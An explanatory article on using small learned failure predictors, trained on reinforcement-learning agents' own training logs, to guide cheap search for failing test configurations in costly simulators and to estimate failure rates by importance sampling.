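# Learned failure predictors as cheap fitness functions for testing agents in costly simulators

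## Why testing an agent in a simulator costs so much

A failure predictor is a small machine-learning model that estimates how likely a trained agent is to fail in a given situation, without running the agent there. Software testing researchers use these predictors to find situations where agents fail at parking cars, driving along roads or keeping robots upright. Testers can also find these failures directly by running the agent in one simulated situation after another, but every attempt requires a full simulator run, and a thorough search can need thousands of attempts.

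The agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a task by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward. The result is a policy, a rule that maps each observation to an action. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights where it will fail.

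An episode is one run of the agent, from a starting situation to success, failure or time-out. Training takes thousands of episodes. After training, the policy no longer changes, and testers look for the starting situations in which the agent still fails.

### Three tasks

The main studies of failure predictors share three tasks. Biagiola and Tonella chose them to evaluate a testing tool called INDAGO in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023).

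In the parking task, the agent controls a car's throttle and steering in a lot with 20 slots, some of them occupied. It must park in a particular slot, facing the right way. At every step the agent loses reward in proportion to its distance from that slot. Reaching the slot earns a bonus, and hitting a parked car brings a large penalty. The episode ends in success when the car is correctly parked, and in failure when it hits another car or time runs out.

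An environment configuration is the list of parameters that sets an episode's starting situation, and each configuration is one test. In Parking it has four parts: the goal slot, the car's heading (from 0 to 1, where 1 is a full turn), the set of occupied slots, and the start position. One example has goal slot 20, heading 0, cars in slots 3, 5, 6, 8 and 13, and a start in the middle of the lot. Biagiola and Tonella encode each configuration for a learning algorithm as 24 numbers: one for the goal slot, one for the heading, twenty zeros and ones showing which slots are occupied, and two for the coordinates of the start.

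Such a list makes a fair test only if the goal slot is empty and the car starts within 10 units of the centre along one axis and within 5 along the other, so that it is neither too far away nor too close to the parked cars to manoeuvre. These validity constraints are meant to keep the task solvable, so that a failure is evidence about the agent rather than an impossible layout. To check this, Biagiola and Tonella resumed training on the failing configurations that their methods had found, and the agents learned to complete every one.

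Even this small parking lot has about 10.5 million possible layouts, because any of the 20 slots can be the goal and each of the other 19 can be free or occupied. Varying the heading or the start position adds more tests.

In the second task, Humanoid, the agent has to keep a simulated two-legged robot walking for 300 time steps without falling. The configuration is the robot's initial joint state, which consists of 47 numbers (24 positions and rotations and 23 velocities). Each number may differ from a reference pose by at most 0.03, so the tests differ very little.

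The third task takes place in the DonkeyCar driving simulator. The agent steers from camera images and fails if the car leaves the road. The configuration is the road, represented as a list of 12 elements. Each element is a command with a value, such as going straight for two units or curving left for three units at 15.2 degrees per unit. That again makes 24 numbers, but the constraints are much tighter than in Parking. A valid track begins and ends with a straight, never crosses itself, and has at least three curves, with at least one of 120 degrees or more and none above 170. A random change to a valid road often breaks one of these rules.

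### Searching for failures

Search-based testing treats finding failures as an optimisation problem. A fitness function scores each candidate test, and a search algorithm looks for candidates with high scores. Pass or fail alone makes a poor fitness function for a good agent, because nearly all candidates pass and get the same score, so the search has nothing to guide it. Testers therefore prefer a graded measure. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), for example, scores driving scenarios partly by how close the tested car comes to other road users.

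Hill climbing is one of two search algorithms that recur in this literature. It starts from one configuration, makes a batch of slightly changed copies (one more parked car, a different heading), moves to the copy with the best fitness, and repeats until nothing improves or time runs out. It is simple, but it can get stuck at a configuration that has better fitness than all its neighbours and is still far from the worst case for the agent.

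A genetic algorithm instead keeps a population of configurations. In each generation it picks fit parents, recombines them, changes the offspring at random and keeps the best. For example, it can recombine two parking layouts by cutting both lists after the first entry, the goal slot, and swapping the rest. If one parent has goal slot 20 and the other has cars in slots 1, 3 and 9, they produce a child with both features. If the first parent's goal slot were 9, the child would have a car parked in its goal slot, and the algorithm would reject the swap as invalid.

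Evaluating the fitness function takes far more computation than either algorithm itself. A configuration sets only the starting state of an episode, and whether the car clips its neighbour depends on a long chain of decisions, each made in the state left by the previous one. No formula gives the outcome from the 24 numbers, so the tester has to run the agent to the end of the episode. Earlier researchers did this for agents in simulated mazes, repeatedly changing the maze and running the agent again. Biagiola and Tonella judged that this would take too much computation to be practical in anything more complex than a maze.

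### What one search costs

A typical genetic search runs a population of 50 for 50 generations, or 2,500 fitness evaluations. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) used these settings on the three tasks above but stopped a search early if it stagnated, so 2,500 was the maximum.

How long an evaluation takes depends heavily on the simulator. For Parking, *Surrogate Reloaded*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft by Braszczyński (2025), gives rough figures of 40 seconds per run and up to 5 minutes in some cases, based on work done on a laptop. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports totals for batches of 50 runs, which imply about 2 seconds per run on its fastest task and 30 to 35 seconds on DonkeyCar. Totals in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) imply about 2.5 seconds per run for the researchers' own humanoid. Sorokin and colleagues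 measured about 30 seconds per test in the driving simulator CARLA and 320 seconds in BeamNG, which models the car body as a deformable object.

Xu and colleagues report that a learned predictor takes about a millisecond per configuration when a graphics card scores configurations in batches, and that a group of ten predictors whose scores they average takes ten milliseconds. The table shows the resulting total times for one search that proposes a single test and for a campaign of 100 searches run one after another on one machine.

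| What the search evaluates | Source of the time | Time each | One search (2,500) | 100 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid episode | Uesato and colleagues | 2.5 s | 1.7 hours | 7 days |
| DonkeyCar episode | Xu and colleagues | 30 s | 21 hours | 87 days |
| Parking episode | Braszczyński | 40 s | 28 hours | 116 days |
| Lane change in BeamNG | Sorokin and colleagues | 320 s | 9 days | 2.5 years |
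| Prediction by a learned model | Xu and colleagues | 0.001 s | 2.5 s | 4 minutes |

Even if the Parking figure is ten times too high, 100 tests would take about 12 days instead of 116, which is still a long wait. The number of episodes is arguably a better measure than hours, since it doesn't depend on the computer used. The INDAGO agents needed between about 7,000 and 11,300 episodes to learn their tasks. Three to five direct searches, each yielding one proposed test, would use as many episodes as the agent's entire training.

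Testing takes even longer when the simulator is non-deterministic. The Humanoid and DonkeyCar simulators can give different outcomes for the same configuration, so Biagiola and Tonella ran each proposed test ten times on these tasks and counted it as a failure only if the agent failed in more than half of the runs. If a direct search also ran every candidate ten times, it would take almost nine days per proposed test for DonkeyCar, and well over two years for a hundred tests. Parking didn't need repeated runs, but at 40 seconds each, they would have increased the time from 28 hours to more than eleven days.

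The comparison is somewhat unfair to direct search, because a search that runs real episodes can report every failure it finds along the way, not just the best candidate at the end. Sorokin and colleagues ran such a search on an emergency-braking scenario in CARLA, and in three hours it executed 360 tests on average, of which 76 were failures. Testing a system that fails that often may not require a predictor. Predictors are mainly useful for agents that rarely fail, where nearly all of the 2,500 episodes would end in a pass, and for slow simulators. In BeamNG, six hours of direct search completed only 70 tests, or about seven generations of a population of ten, which is very few for a genetic algorithm.

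### Why random testing does not escape the cost

The usual way to test a reinforcement-learning agent is to run it on random configurations and count the failures. This is simpler than a search and avoids its 2,500 evaluations per test, but the number of runs needed grows as the agent gets better.

If an agent fails in a random episode with probability p, the chance that n independent episodes all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small and n = c/p, this is close to e⁻ᶜ. The chance of seeing no failure is therefore about 37% after 1/p episodes, 13.5% after 2/p and 5% after 3/p. (The appendix of *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* puts the chance after 2/p episodes above 50%, which does not follow from its own formula.) A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below ε thus needs about 3/ε episodes without a failure. Uesato and colleagues state the requirement more generally, as at least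 1/ε episodes.

Their example is a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company has to drive at least 100 million miles to be reasonably sure that the car is worth deploying, and about 300 million for 95% confidence.

At 40 seconds per episode, showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails in less than 1% of episodes takes 300 runs without a failure, or a little over three hours. For a failure rate below one in 10,000, it takes 30,000 runs and two weeks, and for one in a million, nearly four years. So whether random testing is good enough depends on how often the agent fails. The finished Parking agent that Xu and colleagues re-ran failed in about 1.4% of configurations, so random testing would find a failure about every 70 runs, in under an hour. One of Uesato and colleagues' humanoid agents failed about once in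 110,000 episodes, so a test of a few thousand random episodes would almost certainly have found no failures.

### Faster hardware and simpler simulators

Independent episodes can run in parallel. With 50 processors, a genetic algorithm could evaluate its whole population at once, which would cut one Parking search from 28 hours to about 33 minutes. More processors would not shorten the search further, because each generation needs the fitness values of the previous one, so the 50 generations, at 40 seconds each, must run in sequence. Running episodes in parallel also doesn't reduce the total amount of computing, because the search still simulates 2,500 episodes.

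Researchers use parallel machines to shorten testing. Biagiola and Tonella spread the 210,000 simulator runs of their evaluation over a cluster of 20 nodes, even though they used a predictor to do the searching. Some newer simulators run on graphics processors. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) describes one for traffic, Waymax, that handles up to 128 simulated agents in parallel. Where such a simulator exists and is realistic enough, direct search becomes much more attractive. But a fixed speed-up helps random testing only in proportion, so a hundredfold gain lets a tester check for a failure rate at most a hundred times smaller in the same time. Faster simulation also doesn't speed up tests on a physical robot or car.

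The other option is a simpler simulator that replaces camera or laser sensing with perfect information, and detailed physics with a simple model of motion. The speedup can be modest. In the experiments of Sorokin and colleagues, the simpler simulators were between 1.8 and 4 times faster than the detailed ones, and the two kinds agreed on whether a scenario was a failure only 62% to 79% of the time. Nearly all of that agreement was on passes, as both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios.

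Given equal time, the search in the simple simulator ran about two to four times as many tests as the search in the detailed one, but it found fewer failures that held up when the researchers repeated them in the detailed simulator. On emergency braking, 17 failures held up on average, against 76 from searching in the detailed simulator directly. The counts were 0 against 129 when another car cut in, and 6 against 16 on a lane change. *SimFusion* addresses this problem by using the simple simulator only where a classifier expects the two to agree. A fast fitness function is of little use if it directs the search to the wrong places, and this also applies to learned predictors, which are fast but sometimes wrong.

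### Predict, search, confirm

A failure predictor replaces simulated episodes during the search. It is a function f that takes a configuration e and returns a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means a failure is predicted to be more likely. The search algorithm looks for the configuration with the highest f(e), and it can evaluate thousands of configurations because computing f(e) doesn't involve the simulator. The real agent then plays an episode in the simulator from only the highest-scoring configuration found. This episode is called a validation run, and a failure counts only if a validation run has shown it.

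For 100 Parking tests at the times given above, the predictions take about 4 minutes and the validation runs take 67 minutes. If every evaluation ran a real episode instead, the same 100 searches would take 116 days. The searches take somewhat longer than the predictions alone because the algorithm also has to build and check candidates. Biagiola and Tonella allowed 5 seconds per proposed test in Parking and Humanoid and 30 seconds in DonkeyCar, which they found was enough for the fitness to level off.

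A fast fitness function saves the time spent running the agent, but constructing valid tests can still be slow. When Xu and colleagues ran hill climbing on DonkeyCar, a batch of 50 proposed tests took 30 to 40 hours because the search kept starting from roads at the edge of what the track rules allow, and most of its changes produced invalid roads that it had to discard.

The scheme also needs a predictor trained on examples of both failures and passes. Gathering these by running the finished agent would require the many simulator runs that the scheme is meant to avoid, especially if the agent rarely fails. But the agent has already played thousands of episodes during training, and it failed in many of them.

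## Training a failure predictor on the agent's own training log

Collecting failures by running the finished agent takes far too long if the agent is very reliable. Uesato and colleagues trained their humanoid for roughly 300,000 episodes, after which it failed about once in 110,000 episodes. Collecting 200 failures would require about 22 million episodes, more than 70 times as many as it was trained on. At 2.5 seconds per episode, this would take one machine 21 months.

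The cross-entropy method, a statistical method for rare events, samples situations, keeps those where the agent does worst and samples more like them in the next round. Uesato and colleagues expected such methods to work badly here because they rely on a graded score, and the only signal is pass or fail.

The problem is milder for less reliable agents. The Parking agent that fails in 1.4% of configurations would produce 200 failures in about 14,300 episodes, which would take about a week at 40 seconds each. Some testers could wait that long, but Biagiola and Tonella needed only 8,789 episodes to train their Parking agent from scratch.

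### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues instead train the predictor on episodes from earlier versions of the agent, which fail more often. They call this a continuation approach. It needs no extra simulation, because the training program can record every episode as the agent plays it.

Each record contains the starting situation x, a description θ of the version of the agent that played, and the outcome. For the humanoid, θ consists of two numbers between 0 and 1, which measure how far training had progressed and how much random noise the training program was adding to the agent's actions. The noise makes the agent try new actions, but it can also make the robot fall from a pose it would otherwise handle. A neural network learns to estimate f(x, θ), the probability that version θ fails from situation x. To score situations for the finished agent, the tester sets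 θ to that agent's values and varies only x.

Uesato and colleagues explain why this can work with a simplified case in which the failure probability is a product:

f(x, θ) = g(x) h(θ)

Here g(x) is how hard the situation is and h(θ) is how prone the agent is to failure. If two parking layouts have g = 0.8 and g = 0.2, an early agent with h = 0.5 fails in 40% of episodes on the hard layout and 10% on the easy one, while a finished agent with h = 0.01 fails in 0.8% and 0.2%. Running the early agent for 100 episodes on each layout gives about 40 and 10 failures, which is enough to show which layout is harder. The finished agent would need 5,000 episodes per layout to produce the same counts. In general, if the early agent is r times as likely to fail and the predictor needs a fixed number of failures to learn g, it needs only 1/r as many episodes from the early agent.

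The log provides much less information about h for the finished agent, since it contains few of that agent's failures. The predictor might estimate h as 0.1 instead of 0.01 and so overstate every failure probability tenfold. The hard layout would then score 8% and the easy one 2%, but an algorithm that picks the highest-scoring candidate would still pick the hard one. The same is true of any other error that leaves the candidates in the same order. Xu and colleagues also use only the order of their predictor's scores and do not treat them as probabilities.

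Real failure probabilities don't factorise exactly, because the difficulty of a layout can depend on which version of the agent is driving. For example, an early parking agent might struggle mainly with turning around, and the finished agent only with a slot between two parked cars. A neural network that receives θ as an input can learn such changes, but only if the log contains enough examples of them. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the finished agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

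Progress in training is also only a rough guide to an agent's reliability. Uesato and colleagues took 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training and ran each for 160,000 episodes. Reliability rose and fell during training, and the last version was not particularly reliable. For their failure searches on this task, they therefore tested the version that looked most reliable according to the predictor.

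### INDAGO's data: configurations and outcomes

INDAGO, the tool by Biagiola and Tonella, uses a simpler version of the same idea. Its training data are pairs (e, c), where e is an environment configuration and c is 1 if the agent failed and 0 if it passed. The classifier's input doesn't include which version of the agent played the episode.

If the failure probability factorises and the training program draws configurations at random throughout, this doesn't change how the classifier ranks them. Each configuration is equally likely to be run with any version of the agent, so the classifier learns g(x) multiplied by the average of h. If the probability doesn't factorise, the classifier learns a mixture of the weaknesses of every version in the log, including some that the agent has since overcome. Biagiola and Tonella point out that a recorded failure may be due to the random actions of one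 episode and not to the configuration, and INDAGO has no input for noise that could distinguish the two causes.

They limit the first problem by discarding the start of the log. Early in training the agent acts more or less at random and fails in almost every configuration, so its failures are little help in identifying the hard ones. Uesato and colleagues did the same with their humanoid, keeping only the last 200,000 of about 275,000 episodes.

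Discarding more of the log leaves episodes from agents that more closely resemble the finished one, but it also leaves fewer failures to learn from. Biagiola and Tonella tried discarding 5%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 80%. The best classifiers used cuts of 50% for Parking, 10% for Humanoid and 30% for DonkeyCar, so there seems to be no standard value. Ramai's (2025) Delft bachelor's thesis, *XGBoost as a Surrogate Model for Testing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also treats the cut as a setting to tune, with values from 0% to 90%.

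### Giving failures more weight

Passes still far outnumber failures after the first 30% of the log is discarded. The remaining episodes include 270 failures for Humanoid, 194 for DonkeyCar and 206 for Parking, where failures make up 3.3% of about 6,152 episodes. A classifier that always predicted a pass on Parking would be right 96.7% of the time, but it would be useless for guiding a search.

INDAGO's classifier learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For an episode in which the agent failed, the loss is −log f(e), which is large if the classifier gave that configuration a low failure score. For a pass it is −log(1 − f(e)). Biagiola and Tonella multiply each episode's loss by a weight that depends on its outcome:

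W = N / (|C| · hist(Y))

N is the number of episodes, |C| is the number of classes (two, failure and pass), and hist(Y) is the number of episodes in each class. For the Parking log after the 30% cut, the weights are:

- failure: 6,152 / (2 × 206) ≈ 14.9
- pass: 6,152 / (2 × 5,946) ≈ 0.52

The 206 failures now have a total weight of 3,076, and so do the 5,946 passes. Misjudging one failure costs as much as misjudging 29 passes to the same degree. (The final Parking classifier used a 50% cut. Montero González (2025), in another Delft bachelor's thesis, *Surrogate Reloaded: Fast Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning with Bayesian Neural Networks*, puts the share of failures in that data at about 2%, which would make the weights roughly 25 and 0.51.)

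The weights also change what a score means. If a configuration's true failure probability is p, the weighted loss is smallest when the classifier gives it the score

14.9p / (14.9p + 0.52(1 − p))

A configuration that fails 1% of the time should thus score about 0.23, one that fails 3.3% of the time 0.5, and one that fails 10% of the time 0.76. These scores are far higher than the actual failure probabilities, but they rise with them, so they still rank configurations correctly.

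Testers can get a similar effect by changing the data instead of the loss. Montero González tried duplicating failures, dropping random passes, and adding slightly altered copies of failing configurations. He avoided SMOTE, a standard technique that creates artificial failures by interpolating between real ones, because a configuration halfway between two failures may not be a failure. In Parking, it may not be a possible layout. If two failing layouts have goal slots 4 and 16, the midpoint has goal slot 10, in a different part of the lot, and any slot occupied in only one of them becomes half occupied.

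### The network and how Biagiola and Tonella chose it

INDAGO's classifier is a multi-layer perceptron, a basic neural network in which each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to it. It has one to four hidden layers of 32 units each. Versions with more than one hidden layer use dropout, which switches off half of the units at random in each training step so that the network relies less on quirks of the data. The four-layer version for Parking has about 4,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards.

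Biagiola and Tonella kept the network small for two reasons. The logs contain only around 10,000 examples, each a list of 24 or 47 numbers, so a complex model could easily memorise them. The search also evaluates the network thousands of times, which favours a fast one. Bartlett and colleagues gave similar reasons in 2025 and reused the original INDAGO classifiers. Training is also quick. Xu and colleagues retuned the classifier for their own comparison and trained it in less than ten minutes.

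Biagiola and Tonella trained a classifier ten times, from different random starting points, for each of the 36 combinations of nine cuts and four network depths. They measured precision, the share of predicted failures that are real, and recall, the share of real failures that the classifier predicts. They chose the classifier with the highest precision among those with a recall of at least 10%.

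They preferred precision because false alarms do more harm than missed failures. If the classifier wrongly predicts a failure, the search may move toward that configuration and the tester wastes a validation run on it. On DonkeyCar, where they ran each proposed test ten times, a false alarm wastes about five minutes. A missed failure does no direct harm as long as the search finds others. The minimum recall is still necessary, because a classifier that recognised only one failing configuration could have perfect precision but would give the search almost no guidance.

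| Task | Share of log discarded | Hidden layers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 50% | 4 | 24% | 17% |
| Humanoid | 10% | 1 | 62% | 48% |
| DonkeyCar | 30% | 4 | 25% | 12% |

These figures come from episodes held out of the classifiers' training data. For every 100 failures in Parking, the classifier would predict failure about 71 times and be right 17 times, missing the other 83 failures. The DonkeyCar classifier is about as precise but misses a larger share of failures. Only the Humanoid classifier's failure predictions are right more often than wrong.

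The class weights partly explain the low precision. According to Montero González, the original setup counts a score of 0.5 or more as a predicted failure. With the weights calculated above, even an ideal classifier gives that score to any layout that fails more than 3.3% of the time, and most such layouts may well pass in a single run. A search is less affected because it looks for the highest scores, not everything above 0.5.

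The test set may also make recall look worse than it is. Biagiola and Tonella drew it at random from the log after discarding only the first 5%, so it includes early episodes in which the agent was still failing for reasons unrelated to the configuration. The Parking classifier's training data included nothing from the first half of the log. On the other hand, they appear to have chosen the best of the 36 combinations by their results on this same test set, which tends to overstate the chosen combination's performance. The test set also contains few failures, since a tenth of the Parking log has only about 21 of the 206 later failures.

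Ramai measured the perceptron again on the same Parking log and found a precision of only 9.9%. He also reports an F1-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of 0.161, which implies a recall of a little over 40%. INDAGO's published figures for Parking correspond to an F1-score of about 0.20. So much of the gap probably reflects a different balance between false alarms and missed failures, and the classifier is weak on either measurement. (Ramai's thesis is about a different family of models, which did better.)

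Biagiola and Tonella argue that a weak classifier can still guide a search well enough, because the search only needs a direction to move in.

### When the log contains too few failures

Class weights cannot make up for a log with very few failures. Biagiola and Tonella produced such logs by training a second set of agents on easier tasks: Parking without parked cars, Humanoid with a third of the usual variation in the starting pose, and DonkeyCar with fewer and gentler curves. After the 30% cut, only 17 failures remained in Parking and 13 in DonkeyCar. The weight formula would count each Parking failure 65 times, but the predictor would still have only 17 failing layouts to learn from.

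Their alternative is a regressor, a model that predicts a number instead of a class. It learns how close the agent came to failing, so that a narrow escape counts as evidence even though the log records it as a pass. The tester has to define closeness separately for each task:

- In Parking it is the length of the episode, since an agent that takes a long time to park is probably struggling.
- In Humanoid it is the smallest distance between the height of the robot's abdomen and the limits beyond which the simulator counts a fall.
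- In DonkeyCar it is the car's greatest distance from the centre of the road.

Biagiola and Tonella rescale each measure to run from 0 (a failure) to 1, so the search now minimises the prediction instead of maximising it. They train the regressor to minimise the squared difference between predicted and recorded values. Most of the episodes in these logs are also comfortable passes, so the loss again gives more weight to rare values. They smooth the distribution of values before computing the weights, so each value's weight also depends on how common similar values are.

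A regressor can lose its advantage over a classifier if it is trained to predict a poorly chosen measure. In their searches, the regressor beat the classifier on Humanoid and DonkeyCar but only matched it in Parking. They attribute the Parking result to the use of episode length, because an episode can also be long when the car starts far from its slot. In the ordinary Parking task, a car can also hit its neighbour within seconds, which makes a failed episode short, so the tester would have to label crashes separately. A classifier avoids these decisions because the training program already records whether each episode succeeded.

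### Checking the predictions against the finished agent

The precision and recall figures above compare predictions with outcomes recorded during training, so they measure how well a classifier predicts the failures of the agents in the log. A tester needs to predict the failures of the finished agent. The key assumption of the approach is that these failures resemble those in the log, and two later checks provide evidence on whether they do.

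Biagiola and Tonella ran their finished agents again on configurations that had failed during training, leaving out the first 30%. This produced 31 failures in Parking and 13 in DonkeyCar, where random configurations produced about one failure per hundred tests. In those two tasks, the old failures clearly point to remaining weaknesses. In Humanoid, re-running the failed configurations produced one failure, no better than random testing.

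To test the predictors themselves, Xu and colleagues trained INDAGO's classifier and regressor on outcomes recorded in separate logs for the same three tasks. They then ran the finished agent on held-out configurations to see which ones it failed. They scored each predictor by the area under its precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which measures how well it ranks failures above passes without fixing a threshold. AUPRC is 1 for a perfect ranking and equals the failure rate for a random one.

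| Task | Random ranking | Classifier | Regressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.014 | 0.061 | 0.030 |
| Humanoid | 0.066 | 0.149 | 0.132 |
| DonkeyCar | 0.128 | 0.235 | 0.204 |

The classifier scores about four times as high as a random ranking in Parking and about twice as high in the other two tasks. Its advantage over random ranking was no larger on the outcomes recorded in training, so it seems to lose little when applied to the finished agent instead of the earlier ones. The Parking result is uncertain, however, because it varied a great deal across the ten ways Xu and colleagues split the data. The assumption seems to hold well enough to make the predictions useful, but all the scores are far below 1, so a high predicted risk of failure is still weak evidence that a particular configuration will fail.

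The regressor did worse than the classifier on all three tasks, the reverse of what Biagiola and Tonella had found on Humanoid and DonkeyCar. The number of failures probably explains much of the difference. The logs that Xu and colleagues used contain between 132 and 836 failures, enough for a classifier to learn something from pass and fail alone, while the earlier DonkeyCar log had 13. Humanoid doesn't fit this explanation, since its log had 318 failures and the regressor still did better. But when Biagiola and Tonella re-ran those failures on the finished agent, it fell no more often than it did on random configurations. A regressor may therefore also be worth trying when a log has plenty of failures but the finished agent no longer fails on the same configurations.

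## Running only the riskiest random candidates, and estimating the failure rate

A tester can use a failure predictor without any search algorithm. In the method Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2018, the tester draws n random configurations, scores them all with the predictor and runs the agent only on the one with the highest score. If the agent passes, the tester draws n new configurations and tries again. Xu and colleagues call this method ranking.

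With a perfect predictor, the tester could find a failure faster by repeatedly running the one configuration where the agent is most likely to fail. Uesato and colleagues argued against doing this with a learned predictor because the highest-scoring configuration may be hard to find and the agent may not fail there. If the predictor wrongly gave its top score to a harmless parking layout, the tester would run that layout forever. Ranking uses a new batch of random candidates each time, so one bad score is unlikely to waste more than one run.

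### Finding a first failure

Uesato and colleagues tested ranking on two tasks, with five trained agents for each. In the driving task, the agent controls a car in the racing simulator TORCS and fails if it hits a wall. A configuration is 12 numbers that describe the shape of the track. The agents had trained on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test, which made failures about 20 times rarer. In the humanoid task, a simulated robot has to stay standing, and the configuration is its starting pose. The researchers took about 60 million poses from episodes that another agent had completed without falling, to make sure the task was feasible from each one.

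They scored 1,000 candidates per run on driving and 10,000 on the humanoid. They did not tune these numbers, and also report results with ten times fewer and ten times more candidates. The table shows the average number of episodes needed to find one failure. Random testing is the same as ranking with one candidate per run.

| Task | Candidates per run | Episodes to a failure (median agent) | Range over five agents |
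|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1 (random testing) | 1,000 | 200–2,700 |
| Driving | 100 | 23 | 4–61 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 3–11 |
| Driving | 10,000 | 3 | 2–6 |
| Humanoid | 1 (random testing) | 110,000 | 60,000–180,000 |
| Humanoid | 1,000 | 173 | 57–220 |
| Humanoid | 10,000 | 33 | 19–56 |
| Humanoid | 100,000 | 11 | 7–25 |

At the original settings, the median speed-up over random testing was 198-fold on driving and about 3,100-fold on the humanoid.

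The number of candidates limits the speed-up. If the agent fails in a random episode with probability p, running all n candidates would produce np failures on average, so the chance that the chosen one fails is at most np. Ranking is therefore at most n times as fast as random testing. For the median humanoid agent, finding a failure with 1,000 candidates per run must take at least about 110 episodes on average, and the measured average of 173 is fairly close to that limit. With 100,000 candidates, the limit is about one episode, but the measured average was 11. At that point, the predictor's errors and the randomness in each episode matter more than the number of candidates.

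Larger batches helped at every step, so the highest scores don't seem to have been misleading on these tasks, but larger batches do take longer to score. On the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours to find a first failure. Ranking took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, so it was 61 times faster with training included. On driving, random testing took 2.7 hours and ranking took 1.1 minutes plus 5 minutes of training, so ranking was 27 times faster.

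At 2.5 seconds each, the 33 humanoid episodes take less than a minute and a half, so most of the 6 minutes probably went to scoring 330,000 candidates. At that scoring speed, ranking 100,000 candidates per run would need a third as many episodes but take about 16 minutes, so very large batches are worthwhile only if the simulator is slow.

The speed-ups are this large mainly because random testing almost never succeeded on these agents. About 20% of the tests chosen by ranking failed on driving, and 3% on the humanoid. Xu and colleagues found similar percentages with much smaller speed-ups. They drew 3,000 random configurations and ran the 50 with the highest average score from ten classifiers of the INDAGO type. On average, 2.7 of the 50 Parking tests were failures that the training log didn't already contain, against 0.5 for random testing. The figures were 14.3 against at most 4 for Humanoid,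 and 6.4 against fewer than one for DonkeyCar. (The last random count is surprisingly low, because the same agent failed on 12.8% of the roads from its log when they re-ran it. The newly generated roads may have been easier.)

### Replaying the failures from training

A tester could also skip the predictor and re-run the agent on the configurations where it failed during training. Uesato and colleagues tried this, starting with the most recent failures. On the humanoid, this replay needed about 10,000 episodes to find a failure in the median agent, which made it 11 times faster than random testing but 300 times slower than ranking.

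Replay finds nothing if the agent has since learned to handle every configuration it once failed on, even if it still fails on others. This happened with one of the five humanoid agents, so the researchers had to fall back on random testing. On driving, replay didn't help with any agent. The agents had trained on harder tracks, so fewer than 20 of the tracks they had failed on could come up in the test, and the finished agents passed all of those.

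Replay worked well on Biagiola and Tonella's ordinary Parking agent, but it did no better than random testing on the agents they trained on easier versions of Parking and Humanoid. Replay also can't find failures that aren't already in the log.

### From failures to a failure rate

Ranking can show that an agent fails, but it doesn't measure how often the agent will fail in use. The median driving agent failed in one of every five tests chosen by ranking, but in one of every 1,000 random episodes. To estimate the real rate from the chosen tests, the tester has to correct for how the predictor chose them.

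Importance sampling is the standard statistical method for this. Let P(x) be the probability that configuration x comes up in use, and f\*(x) the agent's true probability of failing there. The failure rate is

p = Σ P(x) f\*(x)

The tester draws configurations from a different distribution, q(x), which favours the risky ones. Each failure then counts not as 1 but as a weight, w(x) = P(x)/q(x), so a failure counts for less if q made its configuration more common. The estimate is the total weight of the failures divided by the number of runs. On average, each run contributes

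Σ q(x) · [P(x)/q(x)] · f\*(x) = Σ P(x) f\*(x) = p

Since q cancels out, the estimate is unbiased for any q that gives every configuration where the agent can fail some chance of being drawn. The predictor is used only to choose q, so a bad predictor makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

How precise it is depends on the variance of one run's contribution, which is

Σ P(x)² f\*(x)/q(x) − p²

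The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the q that makes this as small as possible:

(Σ P(x) √f\*(x))² ≤ (Σ P(x)² f\*(x)/q(x)) · (Σ q(x))

The last factor is 1 because q is a probability distribution, and the two sides are equal when q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f\*(x). The tester should therefore multiply each configuration's probability under P by the square root of its failure probability, then normalise the results to get q.

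The square root of the failure probability is a better choice than the failure probability itself, which would make the weight p/f\*(x). A rare failure in an easy configuration would then count for so much that it could swamp the estimate. If every configuration has some chance of failure, using the failure probability itself gives exactly the same variance as random testing. The square root is a compromise between the two. If the outcome of every configuration is certain, the square root and the failure probability are the same, because 0 and 1 are their own square roots.

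### A worked example

Suppose the predictor is perfect and parking layouts come in three kinds, which make up 90%, 9% and 1% of all layouts and have √f\* values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. The average of √f\* over all layouts is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.023, and dividing each term of the sum by 0.023 gives the share of runs for each kind.

| Layouts | Share in use | Failure probability | Share of test runs | Failures per 1,000 runs | Weight of each | Weighted failures |
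|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.0001 | 39% | 0.04 | 2.3 | 0.09 |
| Tight | 9% | 0.01 | 39% | 3.9 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| Very tight | 1% | 0.25 | 22% | 54.3 | 0.046 | 2.50 |
| All | 100% | 0.00349 | 100% | 58.3 | | 3.49 |

The agent fails in 5.8% of the test runs, but the weights correct the estimate to the true rate of 0.349%. With 1,000 runs, the estimate's standard error is about 21% of the true rate. Random testing would find three or four failures in 1,000 runs, with a standard error of 53%, and would need about 6,700 runs to be equally precise.

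To draw from q, the program draws a random layout x and accepts it with probability √f(x), where f(x) is the predictor's score. If it rejects the layout, it draws another. This is called rejection sampling, and it works because a layout's chance of being both drawn and accepted is P(x)√f(x), which is proportional to q(x). In the example, the program accepts 2.3% of the layouts it draws, so 1,000 runs take about 43,500 predictions, or less than a minute at a millisecond each. The weight of a failure is the average acceptance probability divided by that of the failed layout. For a very tight layout, this is 0.023/0.5 = 0.046. The program estimates the average by scoring many extra random layouts.

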